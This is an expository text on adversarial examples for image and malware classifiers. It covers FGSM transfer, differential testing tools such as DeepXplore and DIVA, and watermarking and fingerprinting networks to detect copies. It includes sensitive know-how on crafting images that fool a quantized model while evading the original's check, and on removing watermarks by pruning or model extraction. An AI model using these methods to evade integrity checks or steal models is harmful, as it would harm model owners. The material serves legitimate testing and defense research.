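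Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences in architecture reduced transfer more than differences in training method. The two studies measure different things and define training method differently. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary with adversarial training, while Hwang and colleagues left adversarially trained networks out of this comparison. A seed control should therefore match A's architecture and training method, including any adversarial training.

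The choice of images and attack also affects the result, so the controls should use the same photographs, epsilons and clipping as the main test. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried to predict transfer from the similarity of networks' internal activations. Their model had a reported accuracy above 90% for some attacks, but results varied between subsets of the data.

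### Putting an interval on the rate

A disagreement rate from 500 photographs is an estimate of the rate on all similar photographs. If $k$ of $n$ photographs produce a disagreement and $\hat{p} = k/n$, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For the 170 disagreements in the invented example, this gives 34% plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, or 29.8% to 38.2%.

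The approximation is poor when there are few disagreements. With 3 out of 100 it gives −0.3% to 6.3%, although no rate can be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 3 out of 100 it runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, and its upper end stays above zero even when there are no disagreements.

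In both formulas, $n$ is the number of original photographs. Applying 20 epsilons to 500 photographs produces 10,000 images, but their results are not independent, because a photograph that produces a disagreement at one epsilon is likely to do so at the next. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

To compare the FGSM rate with the noise control, the tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two rates. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. This interval accounts for variation in the choice of photographs but not for randomness in training. Measuring the effect of that randomness requires several retrained networks. Five networks form ten pairs, but they provide only five independent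 training runs.

In place of the seed control, Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unrelated network matches the recorded label of each boundary input with a probability of one half. They then calculate how few mismatches would be surprising under this assumption. Their algorithm accepts fewer than 42 mismatches out of 100, or fewer than 6 out of 20, as evidence that the remote network is the marked one. Under the same assumption, the chance that an unrelated network produces so few is 4.4% for 100 inputs and 2.1% for 20.

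The calculation is reliable only if the assumption holds. In this scheme the recorded labels are the correct ones, so an unrelated network that happens to classify the altered images well could match far more than half of the labels. Testing retrained networks would show how often that happens.

### Two networks and a compression step

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, describe an October 2025 experiment that appears to test two networks on the same FGSM inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 91.39%, then retrained it on images compressed with JPEG2000 at a quality setting of 80%. The second network reached 90.27% on compressed test images. On FGSM images with an epsilon of 0.02, the first network's accuracy was 62.72% and the second's was 81.59%.

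The paper doesn't specify which network supplied the gradient. The first is more likely, since its accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points and the second's by 8.7. But compression could also explain the difference, and the paper's general description of its attacks allows for a third, similar network as the source. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attack started from the original or the compressed test images. In the method as described, the second network receives a compressed version of each image. If the experiment followed this method, the two networks classified different pixels.

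A table in the paper lists clean accuracies of 85.63% and 83.65% for what seems to be the same pair of networks, with the same FGSM results as the text. Based on those clean accuracies, the drops would be 22.9 and 2.1 percentage points.

The FGSM accuracies differ by 18.9 points. By Klabunde and colleagues' rule, the two accuracies imply that the networks disagreed on between 18.9% and 55.7% of the FGSM images. If the clean accuracies in the text are correct, the networks disagreed on at most 18.3% of the unaltered images, so disagreement must have risen at least slightly under FGSM. If those in the table are correct, the networks could have disagreed on up to 30.7% of the unaltered images, so disagreement may not have risen.

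An accuracy gap also doesn't show disagreements that cancel out. In the invented example with 500 photographs, A labels 26% correctly after the step and B labels 44%, a gap of 18 points. That gap is the 120 photographs that changed only under A minus the 30 that changed only under B, divided by 500. The gap would also be 18 points if 90 had changed only under A and none only under B.

Even the exact disagreement rate would not measure how far apart the boundaries are. Suppose a filter in front of a second copy of classifier A halves every perturbation. A step of 0.5 from (0.4, 0.2) takes the first copy's score to −0.25 but the filtered copy's only to 0.125, so the two disagree although their weights are identical. JPEG2000 might have had a similar effect on the second ResNet-18, and Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas chose it because compression suppresses perturbations. This suits their purpose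 of detecting attacked images, but it means the disagreement rate does not separate the effect of the compression from that of the retraining.

With 10,000 test images, each accuracy is uncertain by only about one percentage point, so sampling error is not the problem. To separate the effect of compression from that of retraining, both networks would have to classify every FGSM image in both raw and compressed form. Repeating this with each network as the source of the FGSM images, over a series of epsilons, would then show where each network changes its label.

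## Why do many of these inputs fool both networks, and how can a search aim at the difference?

If an FGSM step moves an image across both networks' decision boundaries and into the same wrong class, the image does not distinguish the networks. An adversarial example made on one model that also fools another is said to transfer, and transfer can make most of a test set useless for finding differences. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues on handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples revealed a difference between the models under test. Other experiments found a much larger share, but a tester who relies on one network's gradient cannot control that share.

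### Transfer in the 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers, a softmax classifier without hidden layers and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Two classifiers that picked independently and evenly among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. Some extra agreement is unsurprising because a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, but that alone would hardly explain 84.6%.

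The 84.6% covers only the images that the softmax classifier also got wrong. Of all the images that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6%, which means it was wrong on about 65% (54.6/84.6). Its label differed from the maxout network's on the other 45.4%, so nearly half of these images could be used to distinguish the two classifiers. But the maxout network is deep and the softmax classifier has no hidden layers, while a tester usually has to compare networks that are much more alike.

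The same paper reports attacks on an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. With an epsilon of 0.25, FGSM examples that targeted the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Examples that targeted just one of the networks still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. The other eleven networks must have made many of the same mistakes, or they would have outvoted the one under attack. With steps this large, a tester would struggle to distinguish one of these networks from another.

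Goodfellow and colleagues also made adversarial examples on an ordinary maxout network and on one trained on FGSM inputs, then tested each set on the other network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one.

These error rates limit how often the two networks could have disagreed. The ordinary network was wrong on 89.4% of its own FGSM examples, and the adversarially trained one on 17.9% of its own. If these figures describe the same two networks, they disagreed on at least 69.8% of the examples made on the ordinary network, and on between 23.0% and 58.8% of those made on the adversarially trained one. Examples made on the ordinary network were therefore better for telling the two apart. They also caused slightly more errors in the adversarially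 trained network than its own examples did (19.6% against 17.9%), perhaps because training on FGSM inputs had made its gradient less useful for finding inputs it gets wrong.

### How far apart are the boundaries?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all partly resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and so are vulnerable to changes in similar directions. The softmax classifier, which is linear, matched the maxout network's mistakes more often than the RBF network did, which fits this idea. They acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

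Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the boundaries more directly. From an image $x$, they moved in a fixed direction $d$ until the label changed, and recorded the distance:

$$D_f(x) = \text{the smallest } r > 0 \text{ for which } f(x + r d) \neq f(x).$$

They then computed the inter-boundary distance between two models, $|D_{f_1}(x) - D_{f_2}(x)|$. This is the gap between crossings from the two-score example, but measured in the Euclidean norm. They measured it in directions towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random point with a different label.

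The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with as wide a gap as possible) and a neural network, trained to recognise digits or Android malware. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the data. For example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from a digit in the direction of another class, but less than 1 from the other models' boundaries. The main exception was adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine, where the boundaries were much farther apart.

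In their measurements of two neural networks trained on digits, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the average gap to the other network's boundary was 0.32. The attack used a step of length 5, which usually passes both boundaries. When the second network had been through adversarial training, the average gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to prevent transfer at that step size.

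Many directions led to transfer, not just one. If a step along the gradient would raise the loss by more than an error requires, steps at an angle to it may also raise the loss enough. To count them, Tramèr and colleagues proved that a space of $d$ dimensions contains at most

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right)$$

directions at right angles to one another that each keep at least a share $\alpha$ of the gradient's slope. If a fifth of the slope is enough to cause an error, there are 25 such directions. This count treats the loss as linear, so the team checked each direction on the networks themselves.

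For a pair of fully connected networks that classify digits, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the source, and 25 of those also fooled the other network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. The directions that don't transfer are a nuisance to an attacker, but a tester needs them because they change the source's label and not the other network's. The source's gradient doesn't show which directions will fail to transfer.

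Adversarial inputs transfer between two networks because their decision boundaries are close together, but this doesn't explain why separately trained networks have similar boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers one explanation. Images contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label well on ordinary data, and a small perturbation can reverse some of them. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so the same perturbation misleads both. This would also explain why networks often agree on the wrong class, since the altered pattern predicts that class in the training data.

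However, adversarial examples do not always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit dataset on which such examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models were vulnerable to direct attacks.

### Does a stronger attack transfer better?

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that FGSM transferred better than PGD in a test of malware detection, even though PGD finds larger losses on the source. Their target was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 200. The forest has no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its labels and attacked that network. At an epsilon of 0.15, the forest misclassified 52.9% of the FGSM examples and 43.7% of the PGD examples. FGSM did better at all eight epsilons they tried, by about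 6 percentage points on average.

Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its perturbation too closely to the details of the imitation network. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. Although both attacks had the same max-norm limit, PGD's perturbations were 21% smaller on average in the Euclidean norm, which could account for some of the difference. The paper also gives a "transferability score", the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the imitation network. The scores imply a success rate of about 66% on the imitation network for both attacks at every epsilon, although the text says this rate rises with epsilon. The scores therefore can't show that PGD fitted the imitation network more closely.

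The success rates also seem to include the forest's ordinary mistakes, which affected 11.8% of unaltered files. The perturbations changed numerical descriptions of the files, not the files themselves, so some may not correspond to any working program. The experiment is a reason not to assume that PGD transfers better, but one pair of models can't support a general rule.

Better transfer isn't an advantage when comparing networks. Of two attacks that fool the source network equally often, the one that transfers less produces more disagreements. But choosing an attack for its poor transfer is an indirect way to find disagreements, and a tester with access to both networks can search for them directly.

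### A direction that separates the two scores

In the two-score example, A's score is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and B's is $0.8x_1 + 0.7x_2$. The input (0.4, 0.2) scores 0.5 on A and 0.46 on B. FGSM lowers both scores together, and A and B give different labels only for step sizes between 0.307 and 0.333.

If the tester lowers only $x_2$, B's score falls faster than A's because B gives $x_2$ more weight. B's label changes when $x_2$ has fallen by 0.46/0.7, or 0.657, and A's when it has fallen by 0.5/0.5, or 1.0. The step has to be about twice as long as with FGSM, but the labels now differ over a range of 0.343 instead of 0.027, about 13 times as wide. If $x_2$ falls by 0.8, A's score is 0.10 and B's is −0.10, so a small rounding error wouldn't change either label. In the middle of the FGSM range, the scores are only 0.02 and −0.02.

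If epsilon can't exceed 0.5, lowering $x_2$ alone doesn't reach B's boundary, so FGSM is the better choice.

With only two inputs, the tester can find this direction by looking at the weights. For a neural network, a program can maximise an objective that rises with A's score and falls as B's rises. In the example, one such objective is A's score minus $\lambda$ times B's, where $\lambda$ sets how much lowering B's score counts. Its gradient is $(1 - 0.8\lambda,\; 0.5 - 0.7\lambda)$, and the sign of the gradient gives the following steps.

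| $\lambda$ | Gradient | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.2) | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ | both scores rise and neither label changes |
| 1.25 | (0, −0.375) | lower $x_2$ only | labels differ from 0.657 to 1.0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, −0.9) | lower both | same as FGSM |

With $\lambda$ equal to 1, the difference between the scores grows as intended, but only because A's score rises faster than B's. With $\lambda$ equal to 2, the search gives B so much weight that it does too little to keep A's label. So even a search that uses both models can miss the disagreement if it weights them wrongly.

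### DeepXplore's joint objective

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks. The idea comes from differential testing, in which software engineers give the same input to two programs that should do the same thing and investigate any difference in the output. No one has to supply the correct answer, because a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong.

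DeepXplore starts from an input that all the networks give the same class, $c$. It picks one network at random to change. For two networks, with B as the one to change, it maximises

$$F_A(x)_c - \lambda_1 F_B(x)_c + \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_A(x)_c$ and $F_B(x)_c$ are the probabilities that the networks give to class $c$. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test input has activated. The program computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the input, takes a small step along it, and repeats until the labels differ.

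Because the objective uses probabilities, A's part of the gradient shrinks as its probability for class $c$ approaches 1 during the search, so B's part counts for more. The choice of $\lambda_1$ still affects how long the search takes. On handwritten digits, the time to the first disagreement fell from 0.28 to 0.17 seconds as $\lambda_1$ rose from 0.5 to 3. On ImageNet photographs, the search was fastest at 2 and slowest at 3, out of the four values tested.

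The neuron term is meant to make the test inputs more varied. In three runs with 2,000 digits each, it reduced the number of disagreements by about 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues report that it increased diversity, but they measured this as the distance between each new image and its starting image, which doesn't show how much the new images differ from one another. A tester who only wants to know whether two networks disagree can set $\lambda_2$ to zero.

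In DeepXplore, the user chooses what kind of change to allow instead of setting an epsilon. For images, Pei and colleagues let the program brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, alter a single small rectangle, or add small black patches that look like dirt on a lens. These changes can be much more visible than an FGSM perturbation, but they are more like what happens to a real camera. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left in a road scene but turned right into a guardrail when the scene was darkened.

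The search found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements from 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three well-known classifiers. These networks had different architectures and already differed a great deal, so the results are weak evidence of how the search would perform on a network and a slightly altered copy.

### Similar networks take longer to separate

Pei and colleagues tested this by training variants of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. For each variant, they ran the search from 100 starting images, for up to 1,000 iterations, and recorded the average number of iterations before the variant first disagreed with the original.

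| What differed from the original | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 image: none found | 10,000 images: 257 iterations |
| Filters in each convolutional layer | 1 filter: 70 iterations | 4 filters: 19 iterations |
| Training epochs | 5 epochs: 454 iterations | 40 epochs: 210 iterations |

With 100 training images changed, the search took an average of 616 iterations. The number of iterations fell steadily as each kind of difference grew.

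The objective helps explain the pattern. If A and B are identical and $\lambda_1$ is 1, their two terms cancel at every input, so only the neuron term can contribute to the gradient. If the networks are almost identical, the terms almost cancel and leave a weak gradient. The region between the two boundaries is also narrow, so a search step can easily skip over it. The network whose training set differed by one image may well have disagreed with the original somewhere, but 1,000 iterations were not enough to find such an input.

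The disagreements can also help a tester find what caused the difference. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a digit network, one on the correct data and one on data in which 30% of the 9s were labeled 1. They searched for images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabeled images. The task was easier because the team already knew which two classes to examine.

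### Fooling a quantized network but not the original

DeepXplore tested separately trained networks. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) used almost the same objective on a network and its quantized version. The motivation was a possible attack on a company that runs quantized networks on phones but investigates complaints with the original network on its servers. If an image fools only the quantized network, the company's check finds nothing wrong.

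Their attack, DIVA, maximises

$$F_{\text{orig}}(x)_y - c\, F_{\text{quant}}(x)_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $c$ plays the same role as $\lambda_1$. There is no neuron term, and no pixel may change by more than 8/255. The program maximises the objective with up to 20 PGD steps of 1/255. The first of these steps is the FGSM step with the joint objective in place of the ordinary loss, so the change in objective and the use of many steps are separate improvements.

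Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs that all the networks labeled correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the original network still labeled the photograph correctly and the quantized one did not. DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of the photographs across three architectures. PGD, aimed only at the quantized network, succeeded on 30.2% to 50.9%.

PGD was strong enough to fool the quantized ResNet-50 on 98.7% of the photographs, but its success rate under the stricter definition, which requires that the original not be fooled, levelled off at 40.8%. On the other 58% or so, the attack transferred and fooled the original too. DIVA, which uses a different objective, fooled the quantized network slightly less often, on 97.0% of the photographs, but it hardly ever fooled the original.

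PGD's 30.2% to 50.9% is also far above the 18 in 10,000 that Tian and colleagues found for digits. The networks, data and attacks all differed, so it is hard to say which mattered most. One likely reason is that Hao and colleagues' quantized networks differed from the originals by more than rounding. The team trained them for two more epochs while simulating the lower precision, and for 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary photographs, only one of the two networks, the quantized one or its original, gave the correct label.

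The search can also work when two networks have almost the same accuracy. In a face recognition test, the original network was 99.4% accurate and its quantized version was 99.0% accurate, but DIVA made them disagree on 98% of 450 test photographs. The original network correctly identified one altered picture of Nicolas Cage with 93.4% confidence, while the quantized one identified it as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence.

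The method needs the gradients of both networks, which a tester may not have. Hao and colleagues tried two substitutes:

- With access only to the quantized network, they trained a full-precision network to imitate it and used that in place of the original. The success rate was 71.1% to 96.2%.
- With access to neither network's weights, they trained imitations of both. The success rate fell to 30.3% to 77.2%.

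In both cases they computed the images on the imitations where necessary, then tested those images on the real networks. A search on imitations works only if the small differences between the imitations resemble those between the real networks, which is a stricter condition than ordinary transfer requires.

DIVA had much less success on a ResNet-50 trained to resist PGD. With $c$ set to 5, it separated the original from the quantized version on 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD. Setting $c$ to 1.5 worked best, with a rate "10.1% higher" than PGD's. This presumably means 10.1 percentage points, for a rate of about 20.6%, because a relative increase would give a rate below the 12.8% reached with $c$ at 5. Hao and colleagues think that adversarial training leaves a smaller region in which the two networks disagree. The boundaries may also be further from the images, so that an epsilon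 of 8/255 reaches fewer of them.

### Searching without gradients

Some search methods are black-box, meaning they need only the networks' outputs. One of these is DiffChaser, which, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe it, repeatedly alters existing images and checks the two networks' outputs. Its results depend on the images it starts from, and the inputs it produces are variations of them.

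Other methods use a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. Searching among latent vectors keeps the test images plausible, because most vectors near those of real images decode to something recognisable, whereas most random lists of pixel values look like static.

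SINVAD searches with a genetic algorithm. It makes many slightly different copies of one latent vector, keeps those that best meet the objective, combines and alters them, and repeats. To compare two networks, $N$ and $N'$, it begins with an image that $N'$ assigns to class $c$ and looks for an image $i$ that $N$ assigns to another class. Among these it minimises

$$\left(2 + N(i)_c - N'(i)_c\right) \times \text{distance from the starting image},$$

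where $N(i)_c$ and $N'(i)_c$ are probabilities and the distance is between latent vectors. If $N$ gives class $c$ a probability of 0.2 and $N'$ gives it 0.9, the first factor is 1.3. If both give it 0.4, the factor is 2. The search thus favours images on which $N'$ still prefers $c$. As printed, though, the rule doesn't require this, so both networks could switch to the same new class, and a tester should check the final labels.

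Kang and colleagues compared a nine-layer network with the larger VGG-19 on photographs of house numbers. They show several images on which the two disagree but give no success rate, and describe the results as "far from conclusive". Their test of a single digit-recognition network is more informative. They used a similar search to produce 10,000 images near its boundary, then disabled neurons at random and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. The standard deviations, summed over all classes, came to 0.75 for the generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. Disabling a few neurons is a small change to the network, so this is further evidence that predictions on boundary images are sensitive to such changes.

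DiffGAN uses another kind of generative model, a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a latent vector into an image, and its discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. DiffGAN starts from 100 random latent vectors instead of existing images, and its genetic algorithm has two objectives. One is to find images unlike those already found. The other is to maximise the Euclidean distance between the two networks' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ.

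The added 1 matters because two networks can give very different probabilities and still choose the same label. Suppose the networks give two classes probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The distance is 0.42, but the labels match. With (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the distance is 0.28, but the labels differ, so adding 1 raises the score to 1.28. The distance is always below 1 when the labels match, so any disagreement scores higher than any agreement.

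| Method | Access it needs | Inputs it produces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | weights and gradients of every network | existing inputs with a chosen kind of change, such as different lighting |
| DIVA | gradients of both networks, or of imitations | existing images with no pixel changed by more than epsilon |
| DiffChaser | outputs only | altered versions of existing images |
| SINVAD | output probabilities | plausible images similar to a starting image |
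| DiffGAN | output probabilities | new images that need no starting image |

SINVAD and DiffGAN both use the networks' output probabilities to tell which images are getting closer to a disagreement. If a service returned only labels, DiffGAN's measure of the difference between the two networks would be the same for every image on which they agree, so it could not guide the search towards a first disagreement. Both methods also need enough representative images to train the generative model. Even then, some generated images will be unrecognizable, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues discard those that the discriminator rejects or that are too unlike every real image.

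DiffGAN was tested on eight pairs of digit and photograph classifiers with similar accuracy. On average, it found four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a tool that alters existing images, in the same amount of time. The networks in each pair had different architectures, training data or training settings. Disagreements between such networks are easier to find than disagreements between a network and a slightly altered copy, so the result doesn't show that DiffGAN could detect a small change to a deployed model.

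## Can boundary inputs show that one network was copied from another?

The training data determine much of a network's decision boundary, but its exact position also depends on the random seed, the architecture and other details of training. A copy inherits that exact position, while an independently trained network should have a different one. Agreement between a suspect network and the original on inputs whose label depends on the exact position is evidence of copying, because it would be surprising between unrelated networks.

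A matching label is stronger evidence of copying when fewer independent networks would give the same label. Suppose 90% of copies give the original's label to some input. If 10% of independent networks also do, a match multiplies the odds that the suspect is a copy by nine. If 60% do, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, so the second case is common.

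Whether boundary inputs can reveal a copy also depends on how the copy was made. A thief who has the network's file can fine-tune the network (train it a little further), prune it (set its smallest weights to zero) or adapt it to a new task. Someone with only black-box access, who can send the network inputs and see its answers, can train a new network on those answers, which researchers call model extraction. An extracted copy shares no weights with the original, so it may reproduce fewer of the accidental details of the original's decision boundary.

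A network's owner can prepare to detect copies in two ways. A watermark changes the network before release so that it responds to secret inputs in a recognisable way. A fingerprint records the unchanged network's answers to chosen inputs.

### Marking a network with FGSM inputs

Adversarial frontier stitching, the method of Le Merrer and colleagues, is a watermark. Ordinary images would make a poor mark because every accurate network labels them correctly. Training the network to mislabel some arbitrary images would make it recognisable, but could noticeably harm its accuracy. The method uses images near the boundary instead:

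1. Apply FGSM to images that the network labels correctly.
2. Select equal numbers of images whose label changed and images whose label stayed correct. Together they form the secret key.
3. Record the correct label of every image in the key.
4. Fine-tune the network until it gives all of these labels.
5. To test a suspect, submit the key and count the labels that don't match.

With a key of 100 images, the original network mislabels exactly 50 before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The mark is the deliberate change that fine-tuning makes to the boundary, which moves outwards around the 50 mislabeled images. The other 50 limit how far the boundary moves elsewhere.

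Le Merrer and colleagues tested the method on a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network, all trained on MNIST. Embedding a key of 100 images lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 0.8% on average, and the recurrent network lost almost no accuracy. But the team generated several keys and used only those that the networks learned within a set number of epochs, so an arbitrary key might be harder to embed.

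### How many mismatches to allow

A stolen network may no longer match the whole key if the thief has altered it, so the owner has to tolerate some mismatches. Le Merrer and colleagues set the limit with the coin-flip model described earlier, in which an unmarked network matches each recorded label with a probability of one half. The chance of at most $k$ mismatches out of 100 is then

$$P(Z \le k) = 2^{-100} \sum_{z=0}^{k} \binom{100}{z}.$$

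For the 41 mismatches that the rule allows, this gives the earlier figure of 4.4%. The paper's text states a maximum of 42, but 42 would give 6.7%, above its 5% limit.

Real networks do not label images at random. If an unmarked network mislabels a share $a$ of the 50 images that fooled the original and a share $b$ of the 50 that did not, it has $50(a+b)$ mismatches. The test will identify any unmarked network with at most 41 mismatches as a copy, meaning any that labels at least 59 of the 100 images correctly.

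An unmarked network is likely to be mistaken for a copy when epsilon is small, because a slightly altered digit can cross the original's boundary while another network still classifies it correctly. If that network mislabels 30% of the images that fooled the original and 2% of the others, it has only 16 mismatches. With a large epsilon, more of the errors transfer, and unmarked networks have more mismatches. The rule therefore needs adversarial examples that fool unrelated networks, whereas a tester looking for differences between two networks wants the opposite.

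The experiments fit this explanation. Le Merrer and colleagues tested the keys on retrained, unmarked networks of all three types. They report false positives in some cases at epsilons of 0.025 and 0.1, but none at 0.5. They advise owners to choose a large epsilon. At 0.5, FGSM can turn black and white pixels the same mid-grey, so these key images may be far from the boundary and hard to read.

In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of watermarks, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured how often unmarked networks match such keys. They generated 100 keys of 100 inputs each and tested them on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then estimated the share of matches that an unmarked network would exceed only 5% of the time. In the worst settings they tried, this share was 53.3% for CIFAR-10 and 71.6% for ImageNet. The coin-flip rule's 59% threshold was therefore strict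 enough for CIFAR-10, but in those settings it would have wrongly flagged more than 5% of unmarked ImageNet networks.

They also point out that an unmarked network can match more of the key if its developer uses adversarial training. The mark is only robustness on 100 particular images, so the test could wrongly identify a robust network as a copy even if its developer had never seen the original.

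### Does the mark survive changes to the network?

Le Merrer and colleagues also attacked their own marked networks. They counted an attack as plausible only if the network's accuracy stayed above 95%, because a thief has little use for a badly damaged network. The table shows the average number of key images, out of 100, that no longer received the recorded label.

| Network | Attack | Key images lost | Accuracy afterwards | Mark detected |
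|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | prune 75% of weights | 3.6 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Recurrent | prune 25% of weights | 14.0 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Recurrent | prune 50% of weights | 59.9 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional | fine-tune on 1,000 FGSM images | 17.8 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Fully connected | fine-tune on 1,000 FGSM images | 27.7 | 97.2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | fine-tune on 1,000 FGSM images | 37.4 | 98.9% | 88.4% |

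The mark survived well in the convolutional network, but pruning half of the recurrent network's weights removed it every time and lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Compressing the fully connected network by approximating its weight matrices with simpler ones removed the mark in most trials, at an accuracy of 95.3%.

Fine-tuning on FGSM images may be a mild attack on the mark. Le Merrer and colleagues compare it to adversarial training, which suggests that the images had their correct labels. If so, the attack trained the network in much the same way as the marking did. These tests also seem to have used the default epsilon of 0.25, so they don't show whether a mark made at 0.5, where false positives disappeared, survives equally well.

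A thief without the key can't check whether an attack has worked. Le Merrer and colleagues argue that this would discourage repeated attempts, since each one is likely to harm the network further. But they assume that the thief starts from an exact copy of the file, and leave model extraction to future work.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested extraction and many other attacks on eleven watermarking schemes, including frontier stitching. They counted a removal as successful if the suspect's share of matches fell below the measured threshold and its accuracy dropped by at most five percentage points. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not the key or the settings. None of the schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could remove each watermark and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

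Extraction was the most effective approach overall. A thief could use fewer images by starting from a network that already recognised other images and training it on the marked network's answers. On CIFAR-10 this took about 5,000 unlabelled images, compared with about 20,000 when starting from random weights. No single attack removed all eleven marks, but combinations of attacks did.

### Fingerprints that leave the network unchanged

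An owner can't add a watermark to copies of a network that are already released, but IPGuard, a method introduced by Cao, Jia and Gong in 2019, doesn't need one. It generates adversarial examples close to the original network's decision boundary and records the labels that the original gives them. If a suspect network gives the same labels to enough of these examples, IPGuard treats it as a copy.

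Boundary inputs work well when the thief has modified the original file, because most of the boundary stays where it was. They are less reliable for extracted copies, which are trained from scratch on the original's answers. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) found that extracted copies on CIFAR-10 gave the recorded label to 17.6% of IPGuard's inputs on average, compared with 16.3% for independent networks. The AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more of the fingerprint than a randomly chosen independent network, was 0.63.

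Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum therefore search for adversarial examples that transfer to copies but not to independent networks, and call them "conferrable". Let $T_{\text{copies}}(x)$ be the share of copies that give the input $x$ the original's wrong label, and $T_{\text{ind}}(x)$ the share of independent networks that do. The conferrability score is

$$\text{Confer}(x) = T_{\text{copies}}(x)\,\bigl(1 - T_{\text{ind}}(x)\bigr).$$

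An input scores 0 if it fools every network or only the original. To estimate the score, the owner trains 18 copies on the original's answers and 18 independent networks on the correct labels. The owner then uses a gradient search to look for a small perturbation that raises the score, and keeps only inputs that score at least 0.95. With 18 networks in each group, a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so an input passes only if it fools every copy and no independent network.

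The inputs distinguished copies from independent networks less well when tested on networks not used in the search. At an epsilon of 0.01, unseen copies gave the recorded label to 85% of the inputs and unseen independent networks to 42%, for an average score of 0.49. At 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. With larger perturbations, copies gave the recorded label more often but were harder to distinguish from independent networks. The near-perfect scores on the 36 training networks suggest that the search partly overfitted to them, and the team expects a larger collection of networks to help.

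The fingerprint perfectly separated ten unseen retrained copies and independent networks (AUROC 1.0). The threshold for calling a network a copy has to be high because independent networks matched more than half of the fingerprint at an epsilon of 0.025, while random guessing among ten classes would match 10%. This is partly because the inputs often move between similar classes. A network that mislabels a perturbed cat will probably call it a dog, whether or not it is a copy. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum required a match of 75% at an epsilon of 0.025 and 87% at 0.1.

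### Comparing reactions and distances

IPGuard and conferrable examples compare labels, so they can't test a copy that a thief has adapted to different classes. ModelDiff can test such a copy because it compares the networks' lists of distances. Li and colleagues call each list a "decision distance vector" and measure the cosine similarity between the two networks' vectors.

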